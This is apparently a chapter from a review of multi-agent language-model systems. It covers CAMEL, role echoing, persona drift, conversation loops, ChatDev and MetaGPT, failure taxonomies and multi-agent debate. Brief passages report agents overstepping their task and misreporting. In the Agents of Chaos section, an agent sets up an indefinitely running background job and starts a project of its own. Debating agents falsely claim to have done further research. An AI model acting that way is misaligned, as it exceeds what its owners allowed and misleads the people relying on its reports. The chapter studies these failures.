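To test CAMEL, Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks from AI Society and 100 from Code. For each task, GPT-4 turned CAMEL's conversation into one final solution, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own in a single call. People compared the two solutions to the AI Society tasks without knowing which was which, casting 453 votes. GPT-4 also judged the solutions to both sets of tasks.

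| Tasks and judge | CAMEL preferred | Single answer preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society, people | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society, GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code, GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

These margins are wide, even though 453 votes on 100 tasks don't amount to 453 independent tests. Their cause is much less clear. The version of CAMEL's solution that people read was written by GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than the one that wrote the competing answer. GPT-4 was prompted to extract the full solution from the conversation and keep all the details, so it was not supposed to add anything. But it could still have improved the solution by ordering it well and leaving out false starts, and nobody edited the single answer.

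CAMEL also made many more calls to the model. The single answer was a first attempt with no chance of revision, whereas a CAMEL session could go through a dozen or more instructions. One agent told to "continue with the next step" a dozen times might have done just as well. Separating the benefit of conversation from that of extra computation requires comparisons that use equal amounts of computation, which researchers made only later.

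Length probably mattered too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers even when they aren't better. In one of their sample tasks, a filmmaker and a programmer had to create a tool that analyses complex footage and suggests the best cuts. The single answer was a list of six general steps, such as "train the algorithms". CAMEL's solution had three programs, which split a video into images, join images into a video and track faces. It looks far more useful, but none of the programs suggests a cut, and the solution ends with an instruction to develop them further for that purpose.

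So the votes show that people preferred a long, concrete answer to a short, vague one, but they are weak evidence that two agents reason better than one.

Li and colleagues also used their data to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. The model's first-attempt success rate rose from 10.5% to 14.0% on HumanEval, which tests a model's programs by running them. This is a sounder test because nobody has to judge how an answer reads. But the training data also included 110,000 mathematics and science problems that GPT-4 had written and solved without any conversation, so it isn't clear how much the conversations contributed.

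### Do newer models keep their roles?

Role flipping still occurs in newer models. In *Echoing*, a study at the software company Salesforce, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. An agent "echoes" if it drops its role and adopts its partner's. In one example, a customer agent that was supposed to book a room began offering packages as if it were the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one.

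Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. In the three kinds of negotiation, GPT-5 echoed in 2–10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64–73%. Model size did not explain the differences, since two of Meta's small and mid-sized Llama models echoed less often than many larger models. Reasoning models, which write out a longer chain of thought before they answer, echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

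An AI judge made these assessments, but it agreed with human reviewers in 91% of the 150 conversations they checked. All the conversations it assessed had ended in a completed deal, so a company that counted only completed bookings would see nothing wrong, even if its agent had argued for the hotel.

Echoing began on average around the seventh or eighth turn. This may be because the role prompt makes up less of the text as the conversation grows. A 300-token role prompt is 60% of the text after one 200-token message, but less than 4% after 40. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies that fit this explanation, including one from 2024 in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. But length can't explain the echoing in GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which was rare and happened around the third or fourth turn.

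Customer agents may have echoed more than seller agents because companies mostly train these models to help customers, not to act as customers. This explanation fits CAMEL less well, because there the agent that left its role and began giving instructions was usually the assistant.

### Better prompts and better bookkeeping

CAMEL's remedy was a firmly worded prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried this, using three increasingly strict prompts. In the last, they told the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success. The prompts helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate stayed above 60% with all three. Reminding the agents of their roles every few turns led to disordered conversations.

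Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every reply worked better. The program removed this field before passing the message on. Echoing fell to about 9% for the GPT and Claude models in this test. Technical problems kept the Gemini models out of the test, so it is unknown whether this method would help the models that echo most.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suspect that part of the problem is how programs store the conversation. They name CAMEL among the systems that join the messages into one history. If both agents get the same labels in that history, one may mistake its own message for its partner's. Their program keeps a neutral record of who wrote what and relabels it before every call, so that each agent's own messages appear as "self" and the other's as "partner". The wording of the messages stays the same.

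They compared both methods in conversations of up to 20 messages between a client with an invented life story and an adviser. With the simple history, human raters found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The highest rate came from GPT-4o mini talking to itself. With the relabelled history, they found none.

This is impressive for such a small change, but relabelling is unlikely to solve the whole problem. Shekkizhar's agents already had their own versions of the history, and many still echoed. Luo and Laban also measured a slower kind of drift by asking the client the same questions about its worries, feelings and motives before and during the conversation. Relabelling reduced this drift only modestly, and for one of the three models it had no clear effect on motives.

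### Drifting towards the partner

An agent can also keep its name and job but gradually change its opinions or style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to each side. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle whichever side they were assigned, while Grok 4.1 kept to its side. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it.

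Ko and Geiping first let each model debate a copy of itself and converted its last message into an embedding. They then paired it with a different model and measured how far its last message had moved towards the place where the partner usually ends up:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' endpoints when each talks to itself, and $m_{A|B}$ is model A's endpoint when it talks to B. A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The measure ignores the models' movement in other directions, which was at least as large, but it suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its partner as well as its prompt.

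Whether a model drifts from its usual assistant character also depends on the topic. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model played a human user in conversations with other models. Those models stayed close to their assistant character when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or dealt with AI self-awareness. A pair of agents that works only on software may therefore be fairly safe from this drift.

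The models in these studies date from 2024 to early 2026. Newer models may be steadier, but the large differences between models of the same age are a reason not to assume so.

### Loops after CAMEL

Newer models have also fallen into patterns like CAMEL's endless thanks and goodbyes. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other in 2025, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols, as Ko and Geiping recount. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. Loops can also form without role prompts. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models simply replied to each other, and many conversations became repetitive and stayed that way, though the limit of 50 tokens per message may have contributed.

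*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes attempts to cause loops in agents with their own email and chat accounts. A person who did not own the agents asked two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still going after nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens, which is not much text for that long. They were following instructions when they replied to each other, but they also started a project of their own, a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

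In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code so the two could compare. It sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes. This is some progress over CAMEL's agents, which sometimes noted that they were in a loop but could not leave it.

Developers can still rely on stopping rules like Li and colleagues' if they remember to include them. Luo and Laban, for example, have a separate model check the latest messages for thanks and goodbyes and end the conversation when it finds them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without a reliable limit and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the total, though the scan may have missed others. The cases included tool calls and retries as well as conversations between agents.

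## ChatDev and MetaGPT: agents organised as a software company

CAMEL's agents ended their session with a faulty trading bot that neither of them had tested. In the summer of 2023, two projects tried to prevent this sort of failure by organising agents like a software company, with job titles, phases and checks. ChatDev's agents develop software by talking in pairs, while MetaGPT's agents mostly write documents for each other.

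### A board game in ChatDev

Gomoku is a board game in which two players each try to get five stones in a row. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, use it as their example. The user types "develop a Gomoku game", and the program takes the agents through three phases:

1. In the design phase, two agents playing the chief executive and the chief technology officer discuss matters such as who the game is for and what its interface should look like.
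2. In the coding phase, a programmer writes a first version and then fills in the parts that are still missing.
3. In the testing phase, a reviewer reads the code and suggests changes. A tester then runs it and passes any error messages to the programmer.

*Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, lists seven roles, including a product officer and a designer. But only two agents talk at a time, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Qian and colleagues used CAMEL's style of role prompt to stop the two from swapping roles. A conversation ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

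In the Gomoku game, the reviewer might find that the function that detects five in a row is only a placeholder, and the programmer would write it. The tester might then get an error because the code uses a module it never imported. Both problems are typical. Unwritten functions made up 35% of the discussion in code reviews, and missing modules made up 46% of the errors in testing.

ChatDev also limits what passes from one phase to the next. In slightly simplified notation, the agents in phase $i+1$ start with

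$$\tilde{M}^{i} = \bigcup_{j=1}^{i} \tau(M^{j}),$$

where $M^{j}$ is the whole conversation of phase $j$ and $\tau$ extracts the solution the agents agreed on. This keeps prompts short and abandoned ideas out of them. The drawback is that the tester can't see why the designers wanted something.

Another safeguard is meant to handle vague instructions, which Qian and colleagues blame for many of the models' mistakes. ChatDev's assistant may ask questions before it answers, whereas CAMEL's prompts forbade the assistant to instruct its partner. For example, if the instructor writes that a module is missing, ChatDev's assistant asks for the module's exact name before changing the code.

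### The same game as a series of documents

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) doubted that free conversation was good enough for complex work. They compared it to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. Their agents instead follow written procedures, and each role must produce a document in a fixed format.

MetaGPT's test tasks also include Gomoku, in a version with a computer opponent. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document, which includes short statements of what a user wants to do, such as choosing a stronger opponent. The architect uses this document to list the files, data structures and interfaces. The project manager divides the files into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer writes tests for it.

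The agents publish their documents to a shared pool, and each subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements but has little need for test reports. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on are available.

In early versions of MetaGPT, the agents overlooked errors when they reviewed code by reading it. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write tests, run them and fix the code, retrying up to three times.

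Fixed formats don't help much if the content is wrong. In the paper's example, the user asks for an app for drawing images, but the requirements document describes a tool that shows the colour values of a point on the screen. The architect designs this tool, calls it `color_meter` and notes that the requirement is clear. The quality engineer tests whether the colour starts as black and can change to white, but doesn't test drawing.

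Hong and colleagues report that the result was a working drawing app, so they may have printed documents from two different runs. Still, an error in a real requirements document could spread this way, because each agent works mainly from earlier documents and no step sends the result back to the user.

### Two papers, two winners

In results from 2023 and 2024, both teams reported that their own system did best. Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. They used GPT-3.5 and 1,200 short software descriptions.

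| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without placeholders | 50.2% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Programs that run | 35.8% | 41.5% | 88.0% |
| Similarity of code and request (0 to 1) | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| Quality (product of the three) | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Tokens per program | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |

ChatDev's quality score is $0.560 \times 0.880 \times 0.802 \approx 0.395$, which is 2.6 times MetaGPT's. Most of that lead comes from the second row. But none of these measures tests whether the program does what it should. A Gomoku game that starts, has no placeholders and doesn't detect five in a row would pass the first two tests, and the third only compares embeddings of the code and the request. Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons, though GPT-4 preferred them in only 57%.

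Qian and colleagues also removed parts of ChatDev to see which ones mattered. Quality fell to 0.309 without the assistant's questions and to 0.221 without the role descriptions, the largest drop. The role descriptions helped because they made the instructions more detailed. For example, a programmer agent whose role mentions a preference for graphical interfaces builds one, but without that line it writes a text-only program. A single agent could have received the same detailed instructions.

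Hong and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They had people rate how well programs ran, from 1 to 4, on seven small software tasks, five of them games. MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, while AutoGPT scored 1 on every task. MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer manual corrections than ChatDev's, averaging 0.83 compared with 2.5.

The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. In a test on five tasks, MetaGPT's rating was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5, perhaps because a weak model writes poor specifications that the other agents build on. Seven tasks are also very few, and each team had to set up its competitor's system. It is therefore hard to conclude from these papers whether talking or writing documents works better.

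On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, MetaGPT solved 85.9%, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. But when Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves and used a simple filter to extract the code from its replies, it averaged 81.2%. Running and fixing the code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that step it would have scored 81.7%, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

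Each HumanEval problem requires only a single function, so a company of agents has little to organise. The roles may matter more on larger programs. In a test on only two tasks, an engineer agent working alone scored 1.0 for how well its programs ran and cost $0.92, while a team with four roles scored 4.0 and cost $1.39.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework for programming conversations between agents. An AutoGen agent is anything that can receive and answer messages, and its answers can come from a language model, a person or a tool that runs code. Developers use both code and plain-language prompts to control who replies to whom and when the conversation stops.

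### Fourteen ways to fail

By 2025, there were enough of these systems to compare their failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected traces (complete logs of what the agents wrote and did during a run) from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen.

They started with 150 traces and no fixed list of failures. Expert annotators described what had gone wrong, grouped similar problems and revised the definitions where they disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

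$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88, which is high. If chance alone produced 80% agreement, for example, the annotators would have to agree on 97.6% of labels to reach it. But they had discussed the definitions at length by then, and newcomers would probably agree less often.

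A language model then labelled the larger collection, marking each of 14 failure modes as present or absent. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.77 in one test and 0.79 in another, according to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a blog summary of the published version. The public dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from eight benchmarks and five language models.

| Group | Failure modes |
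|---|---|
| System design issues, 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role description (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
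| Task verification, 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of all failures in the dataset, so a run with three failures counts three times. Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from an earlier version with about 200 traces. Each share changed by less than five percentage points when the sample grew about eightfold, so the rough split seems fairly stable.

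Many of these failures can also happen to an agent working alone. AutoGPT, for example, repeated steps, lost track of its history and misjudged when it had finished. Only three modes clearly involve a second agent: withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification. Together they make up less than 10% of the total. The table is therefore a good guide to what goes wrong in teams, but weak evidence that teamwork causes these failures.

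One trace does show a failure between agents. In AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, a supervisor agent gave the agent in charge of the phone app a job that required a login. The app accepted usernames only in a particular format, and the phone agent had access to this rule but didn't pass it on. The supervisor sent a username in the wrong format and, when the login failed, didn't ask why. After more failed attempts, the task failed. The trace is an example of both withholding information and not asking for clarification. ChatDev addresses the second problem by having agents ask questions before they answer.

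ChatDev had trouble with verification. In one case, its agents wrote an unusable chess program that passed their review because the reviewers checked whether the code would compile but not whether it followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev without changing the model, GPT-4o. The product officer had sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too soon, so they first changed the prompts to let only the senior agent close a conversation. They also gave the agents that check the code more specific instructions. Separately, they changed the structure so that work went back for revision, up to a fixed limit, until the technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment.

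| ChatDev version | ProgramDev | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On ProgramDev, a set of small programs such as games, the new structure raised the success rate by more than half, so organisation clearly made some difference. But ChatDev still failed at most of the tasks. The sample also seems to have been small, since these percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32.

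Agents that belong to different owners may also fail differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose members each keep their own private context. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, which make up about a fifth of the failures in Cemri's data, don't arise in the same form in these teams. Other problems occur instead, such as a team not discovering that one of its members has the ability it needs.

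### How many agents does a web project need?

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because of the extra communication. If everyone can talk to everyone, a team of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 28 for 8 members and 496 for 32. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) tested whether agents have a similar problem.

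They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The model, the task descriptions and the role prompts stayed the same. They then divided the total number of tokens, $T_t(n)$, by the number of agents:

$$T_p(n) = \frac{T_t(n)}{n}$$

This number fell at first and then rose, with its lowest point at around eight agents for most of the applications. Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum.

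That conclusion is misleading if taken as advice on team size. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens. Tokens per agent can fall simply because the tokens a project needs regardless of team size are divided among more agents. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens whatever the size of the team, plus 2,000 per agent, plus $1{,}000 \times n^2$ for coordination among $n$ agents. One agent then uses 67,000 tokens. Eight agents use 18,000 each, the lowest for any team size, but 144,000 in total. Eight might still be a good choice if larger teams produced better software, but Wu and colleagues don't report quality by team size.

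They do report quality in a second experiment, on a team with a central coordinator and specialists who rarely contact each other directly. Brooks also proposed this arrangement, comparing it to a surgical team. With eight agents, it needs only seven main lines of communication. The coordinated team completed an average of 84% of the required functions across five web applications, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. But it also used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the way the team was organised may not fully explain the difference.

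Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the single-agent baseline. It completed 82.0% of the functions, and the coordinated team completed 85.7%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team was about a third slower. The difference in completion is too small to mean much, given that the team's score on one application, for borrowing equipment, was 78% in the comparison with MetaGPT and 100% in the comparison with Claude Code.

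These applications were small, with fewer than 1,100 lines of working code each, and the model in the second experiment had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens. A team might have a bigger advantage on a project too large to fit in one agent's context window.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner described a project of that size in July 2026. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and he reported that about 50 agent workflows had ported Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising them. The programs ChatDev wrote for its 2023 paper averaged 144 lines.

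This is Sumner's own account, and he has a stake in the result, because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025. Line count is also a poor measure of how well the new version works. But even if the port needed a lot of repair afterwards, it would be far beyond anything ChatDev or MetaGPT could have attempted.

Better models are probably the main reason, since METR's time horizons for single agents have grown so quickly. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) also supports this explanation. It reran several multi-agent systems from the ChatGPT era with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that their advantage over single agents had shrunk, though they still cost much more to run.

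The tests available for a port also matter. Porting means rebuilding an existing program, usually in another programming language. The old version shows what the new one should do, and developers can often reuse its tests. Agents can then check their work against something outside their own conversation, which the chess program's reviewers could not do. The agents building the drawing app had only a sentence from the user and the product manager's interpretation of it.

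The organisation had also changed. Dozens of workflows could run in parallel on different parts of the code, and an engineer could step in, whereas ChatDev's agents took turns and had no human to ask. These changes probably explain much of the speed. They may not have made the code any better, since Sumner's account doesn't compare the port with one written by a single agent given the same model, the same tests and more time.

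## Debate between copies of a model: the 2023 experiment

In multi-agent debate, all the agents get the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own, whereas ChatDev and MetaGPT give each agent a different job. Du, Li and colleagues at MIT and Google presented the best-known version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Their agents were usually copies of one model, so no agent had information that the others lacked. But a model's output is partly random, so copies often give different answers, and the team wanted to know whether the copies could use those differences to find mistakes.

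### The procedure

1. The program sends the question to each agent separately, and each writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The program copies each agent's answer into the prompts of all the others.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, with its own earlier answer still in its history.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, the program takes the most frequent final answer.

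In symbols, agent $i$'s answer in round $r$ is

$$x_i^{(1)} = f(q), \qquad x_i^{(r)} = f\big(h_i^{(r-1)}, \{x_j^{(r-1)} : j \neq i\}\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $q$ is the question and $h_i^{(r-1)}$ is everything agent $i$ has read and written so far. With $N$ agents and $R$ rounds, the program calls the model $N \times R$ times.

In the code that Du and colleagues released, the independent answers count as the first round, so a two-round debate gives each agent only one chance to revise. The name "debate" is slightly misleading, since no agent has a side to defend and nobody picks a winner.

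### The treasure chest

In one of the team's examples, two agents had three rounds to solve a school problem about the number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes $175 - 35 = 140$ rubies and $2 \times 140 = 280$ emeralds, for a total of 595 gems.

Agent 2 got this right immediately. Agent 1 called the number of rubies $x$, mistakenly wrote the number of emeralds as $2(x - 35)$ and arrived at a total of $3x + 105$. It then overlooked that the problem fixes $x$ at 140, tried a few values and settled on 40, which gave a total of 225.

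In the second round, after reading agent 2's solution, agent 1 accepted that there were 140 rubies. But it still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, this time as $2 \times 140 - 35 = 245$, and got 560. In the third round it gave up this answer too and agreed on 595.

A vote on the first answers would have been a tie, so the exchange clearly helped, though it is harder to say how. Agent 1 made a real correction in its second answer, but in the third round it did no new calculation and only wrote that it agreed. It may have checked agent 2's reasoning or simply given in.

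### Results on five tasks

For the main experiments, Du and colleagues used three copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two rounds of debate. The agents solved arithmetic problems such as $12 + 15 \times 21 + 0 - 3 \times 27$, school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They also wrote short biographies of computer scientists and named legal moves in chess positions.

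The table gives the percentages that Du and colleagues (2024) reported in the conference version of the paper.

| Task | One agent | One agent, checking itself | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | – | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
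| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate did best on every task. The comparison with a majority vote matters most, because a vote also uses several copies of the model but involves no communication. On arithmetic, debate led the vote by 12.8 points in the 2023 preprint, where the vote scored 69.0%, but by 6.8 points in the 2024 version. The preprint's table of factual tasks (biographies, MMLU and chess moves) did not include a majority vote. The 2024 version adds one for MMLU and chess, but not for biographies, because there is no obvious way to count votes among three different texts.

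The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much a result might change with a different sample of problems. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 problems and a success rate of 67%, the standard error is 4.7 points. If the team had repeated the test many times with new problems, about two thirds of the results would have been within one standard error of the true rate.

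In school mathematics, this gives a range of 77.1–84.9% for the vote and 81.5–88.5% for debate. The ranges overlap, and the two methods differ by only four problems out of 100. Debate may still have been better, but four problems are too few to show whether it was. If both methods were tested on the same 100 problems, as seems likely, counting the problems that only one of them solved would be more informative than comparing the ranges, though still not conclusive. The ranges for MMLU also overlap, even between debate and a single agent.

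The arithmetic result is stronger, at least compared with a single agent, though the ±2.3 for debate looks too small. A score of 81.8% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.9 points. The team may have used more problems, or it may have counted the three agents' final answers separately. Counting them separately would make the result look more precise than it is, because agents that have just agreed with each other don't give independent answers.

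Debate also used more computation. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls to the model, whereas a vote among three agents takes three. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a later re-evaluation in ICLR Blogposts, did not find that debate methods used extra computation effectively.

A different problem with the biography scores is that they can rise even when the biographies contain no more correct facts than before. In the released code, GPT-3.5 compares each biography with a list of known facts and answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each one, and the program leaves the uncertain cases out of the score. Agents can therefore score higher by dropping a doubtful date after reading each other's versions. That may still be useful to a reader, who is probably better off without a date than with a wrong one.

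### Uncertain facts and agreeable agents

Du and colleagues argue that debate works partly because copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is uncertain about a fact. When they asked the agents directly how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, so disagreement between copies was a better sign of uncertainty.

In one debate, one agent wrote that the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain, and another that he was born in Cuba. After one exchange, both answered Cuba, which is correct. Both also claimed to have done further research, although neither could look anything up. When all copies gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggest that "ease of persuasion" could therefore measure how sure a model is.

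In some cases, every agent started out wrong and the debate still produced the right answer. Asked for $8 + 14 \times 15 + 20 - 3 \times 26$, three agents answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading each other's work, all three gave the correct answer, 160. A vote on the first answers could not have produced this result, since no agent had proposed it.

This is probably the best argument for debate over voting, but the examples don't show how much of the gain came from the other agents. Some of it may have come from trying again, since a single agent that checked its own arithmetic improved from 67.0% to 72.1%.

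The agents' readiness to change their minds was also a weakness. Du and colleagues call them relatively "agreeable", perhaps because developers train these models to follow instructions and please people. In the preprint, they also report that prompts which made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. In school mathematics, agents told to use other agents' opinions "as additional advice" took longer to agree than agents asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", but were right more often in the end.

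Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that debating agents can agree on a false one. An agent can also keep a false claim that the other agent never made. In a debate about the computer scientist David S. Johnson, one agent credited him with the 2013 Turing Award, which he never won. The other agent's biography didn't include the award, but the first agent kept it in its revised version and added a prize from the other's list.

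### Opposed sides and a moderator

In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) published *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, which uses a format closer to an ordinary debate. They found that when a model reviewed its own work, it rarely came up with a new idea once it had settled on an answer, even if the answer was wrong. They call this "degeneration of thought".

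One of their examples is a puzzle about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around its outside without slipping. How many times does A turn? The tempting answer is three, because B's circumference is three times A's. But if A has radius $r$, its centre travels along a circle of radius $r + 3r = 4r$, so the number of turns is

$$\frac{2\pi \times 4r}{2\pi r} = 4.$$

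A model working alone answered three, reviewed its formula and said it was confident. In the debate, a second agent, instructed to disagree with the first, pointed out that A also makes one turn by travelling around B. A third agent, the moderator, accepted four as the answer.

The moderator reads both sides after each round and either names an answer or lets the debate continue, up to three rounds. All three agents normally use the same model. This setup differs from debates designed to help a weaker judge check stronger debaters, which have a separate literature.

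Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions with a tempting wrong answer:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, reviewing its own answer | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5, majority vote | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5, debate with a moderator | 37.0% |
| GPT-4, one answer | 51.0% |

Debate beat the vote by 15 questions, but using a better model helped far more than any of these methods. The translation results favoured debate more. In a Chinese sentence about destroying an enemy division, the verb literally means "eat up", and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated it that way. GPT-3.5 with debate wrote "eliminate". On sentences with similarly ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5 with debate 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4 and 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone. On two other kinds of ambiguity, debate's lead over GPT-4 was 0.04 points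 or less.

The choice of tasks probably helped, since an agent that has to contradict the obvious answer will often be right when that answer is usually wrong. In 200 translation debates between copies of GPT-3.5, the moderator chose the dissenting side 104 times and the first side 87 times. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the dissenting side won 124 to 67. Debate with forced dissent also helped on ordinary questions, raising GPT-3.5's score on the GSM8K math problems from 70.2% with step-by-step reasoning to 73.8%.

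Liang and colleagues found that debaters can be too agreeable or too contrary. Translations were worse when the prompt required both sides to agree on everything, but requiring them to disagree on every point did not give the best results either. The default prompt told the debaters only that they didn't have to agree fully. The other team also found that agents can be too agreeable.

The two papers' results differ on whether more agents and longer debates help. On Du and colleagues' arithmetic problems, accuracy rose with more agents and more rounds. In Liang and colleagues' translations, ratings fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four, and forcing a debate to continue after the first round made the result worse. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with long texts. The kind of task may also matter, because an agent can recheck a sum step by step, while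 revising a good translation again can easily make it worse.

### Personas that grade text

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, used debate to grade text. The agents read two chatbots' answers to an open-ended question, such as how to deal with stress, and discuss which is better. Each agent has its own persona, for instance a critic, a psychologist or a member of the general public. The agents don't have to agree. The program takes a majority vote if they are choosing between answers, or averages their scores if they are giving them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still presents this system alongside the other two.

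The main test had 80 questions, each with a pair of answers that three people had already compared. Two agents with different personas discussed each pair for two turns. With ChatGPT, agreement with the human majority rose from 53.8% for a single agent to 60.0%, and with GPT-4 it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%. The gains were five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4, and each score had a standard error of roughly 5.5 points. The three people averaged 71.7%, but the comparison favours them because each person's own judgement counted towards the majority.

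When both ChatGPT agents had the same persona, they scored 53.8%, the same as a single agent. Chan and colleagues conclude that diverse roles are essential. But they had set the randomness of the model's output to zero, so two agents with the same prompt had little to disagree about. The code for Du and colleagues' experiment left the randomness at its default, and debate between agents with identical prompts improved results. Giving those agents personas such as professor, doctor and mathematician raised the MMLU score further, from 71.1% to 74.2%, though the difference is less than one standard error.

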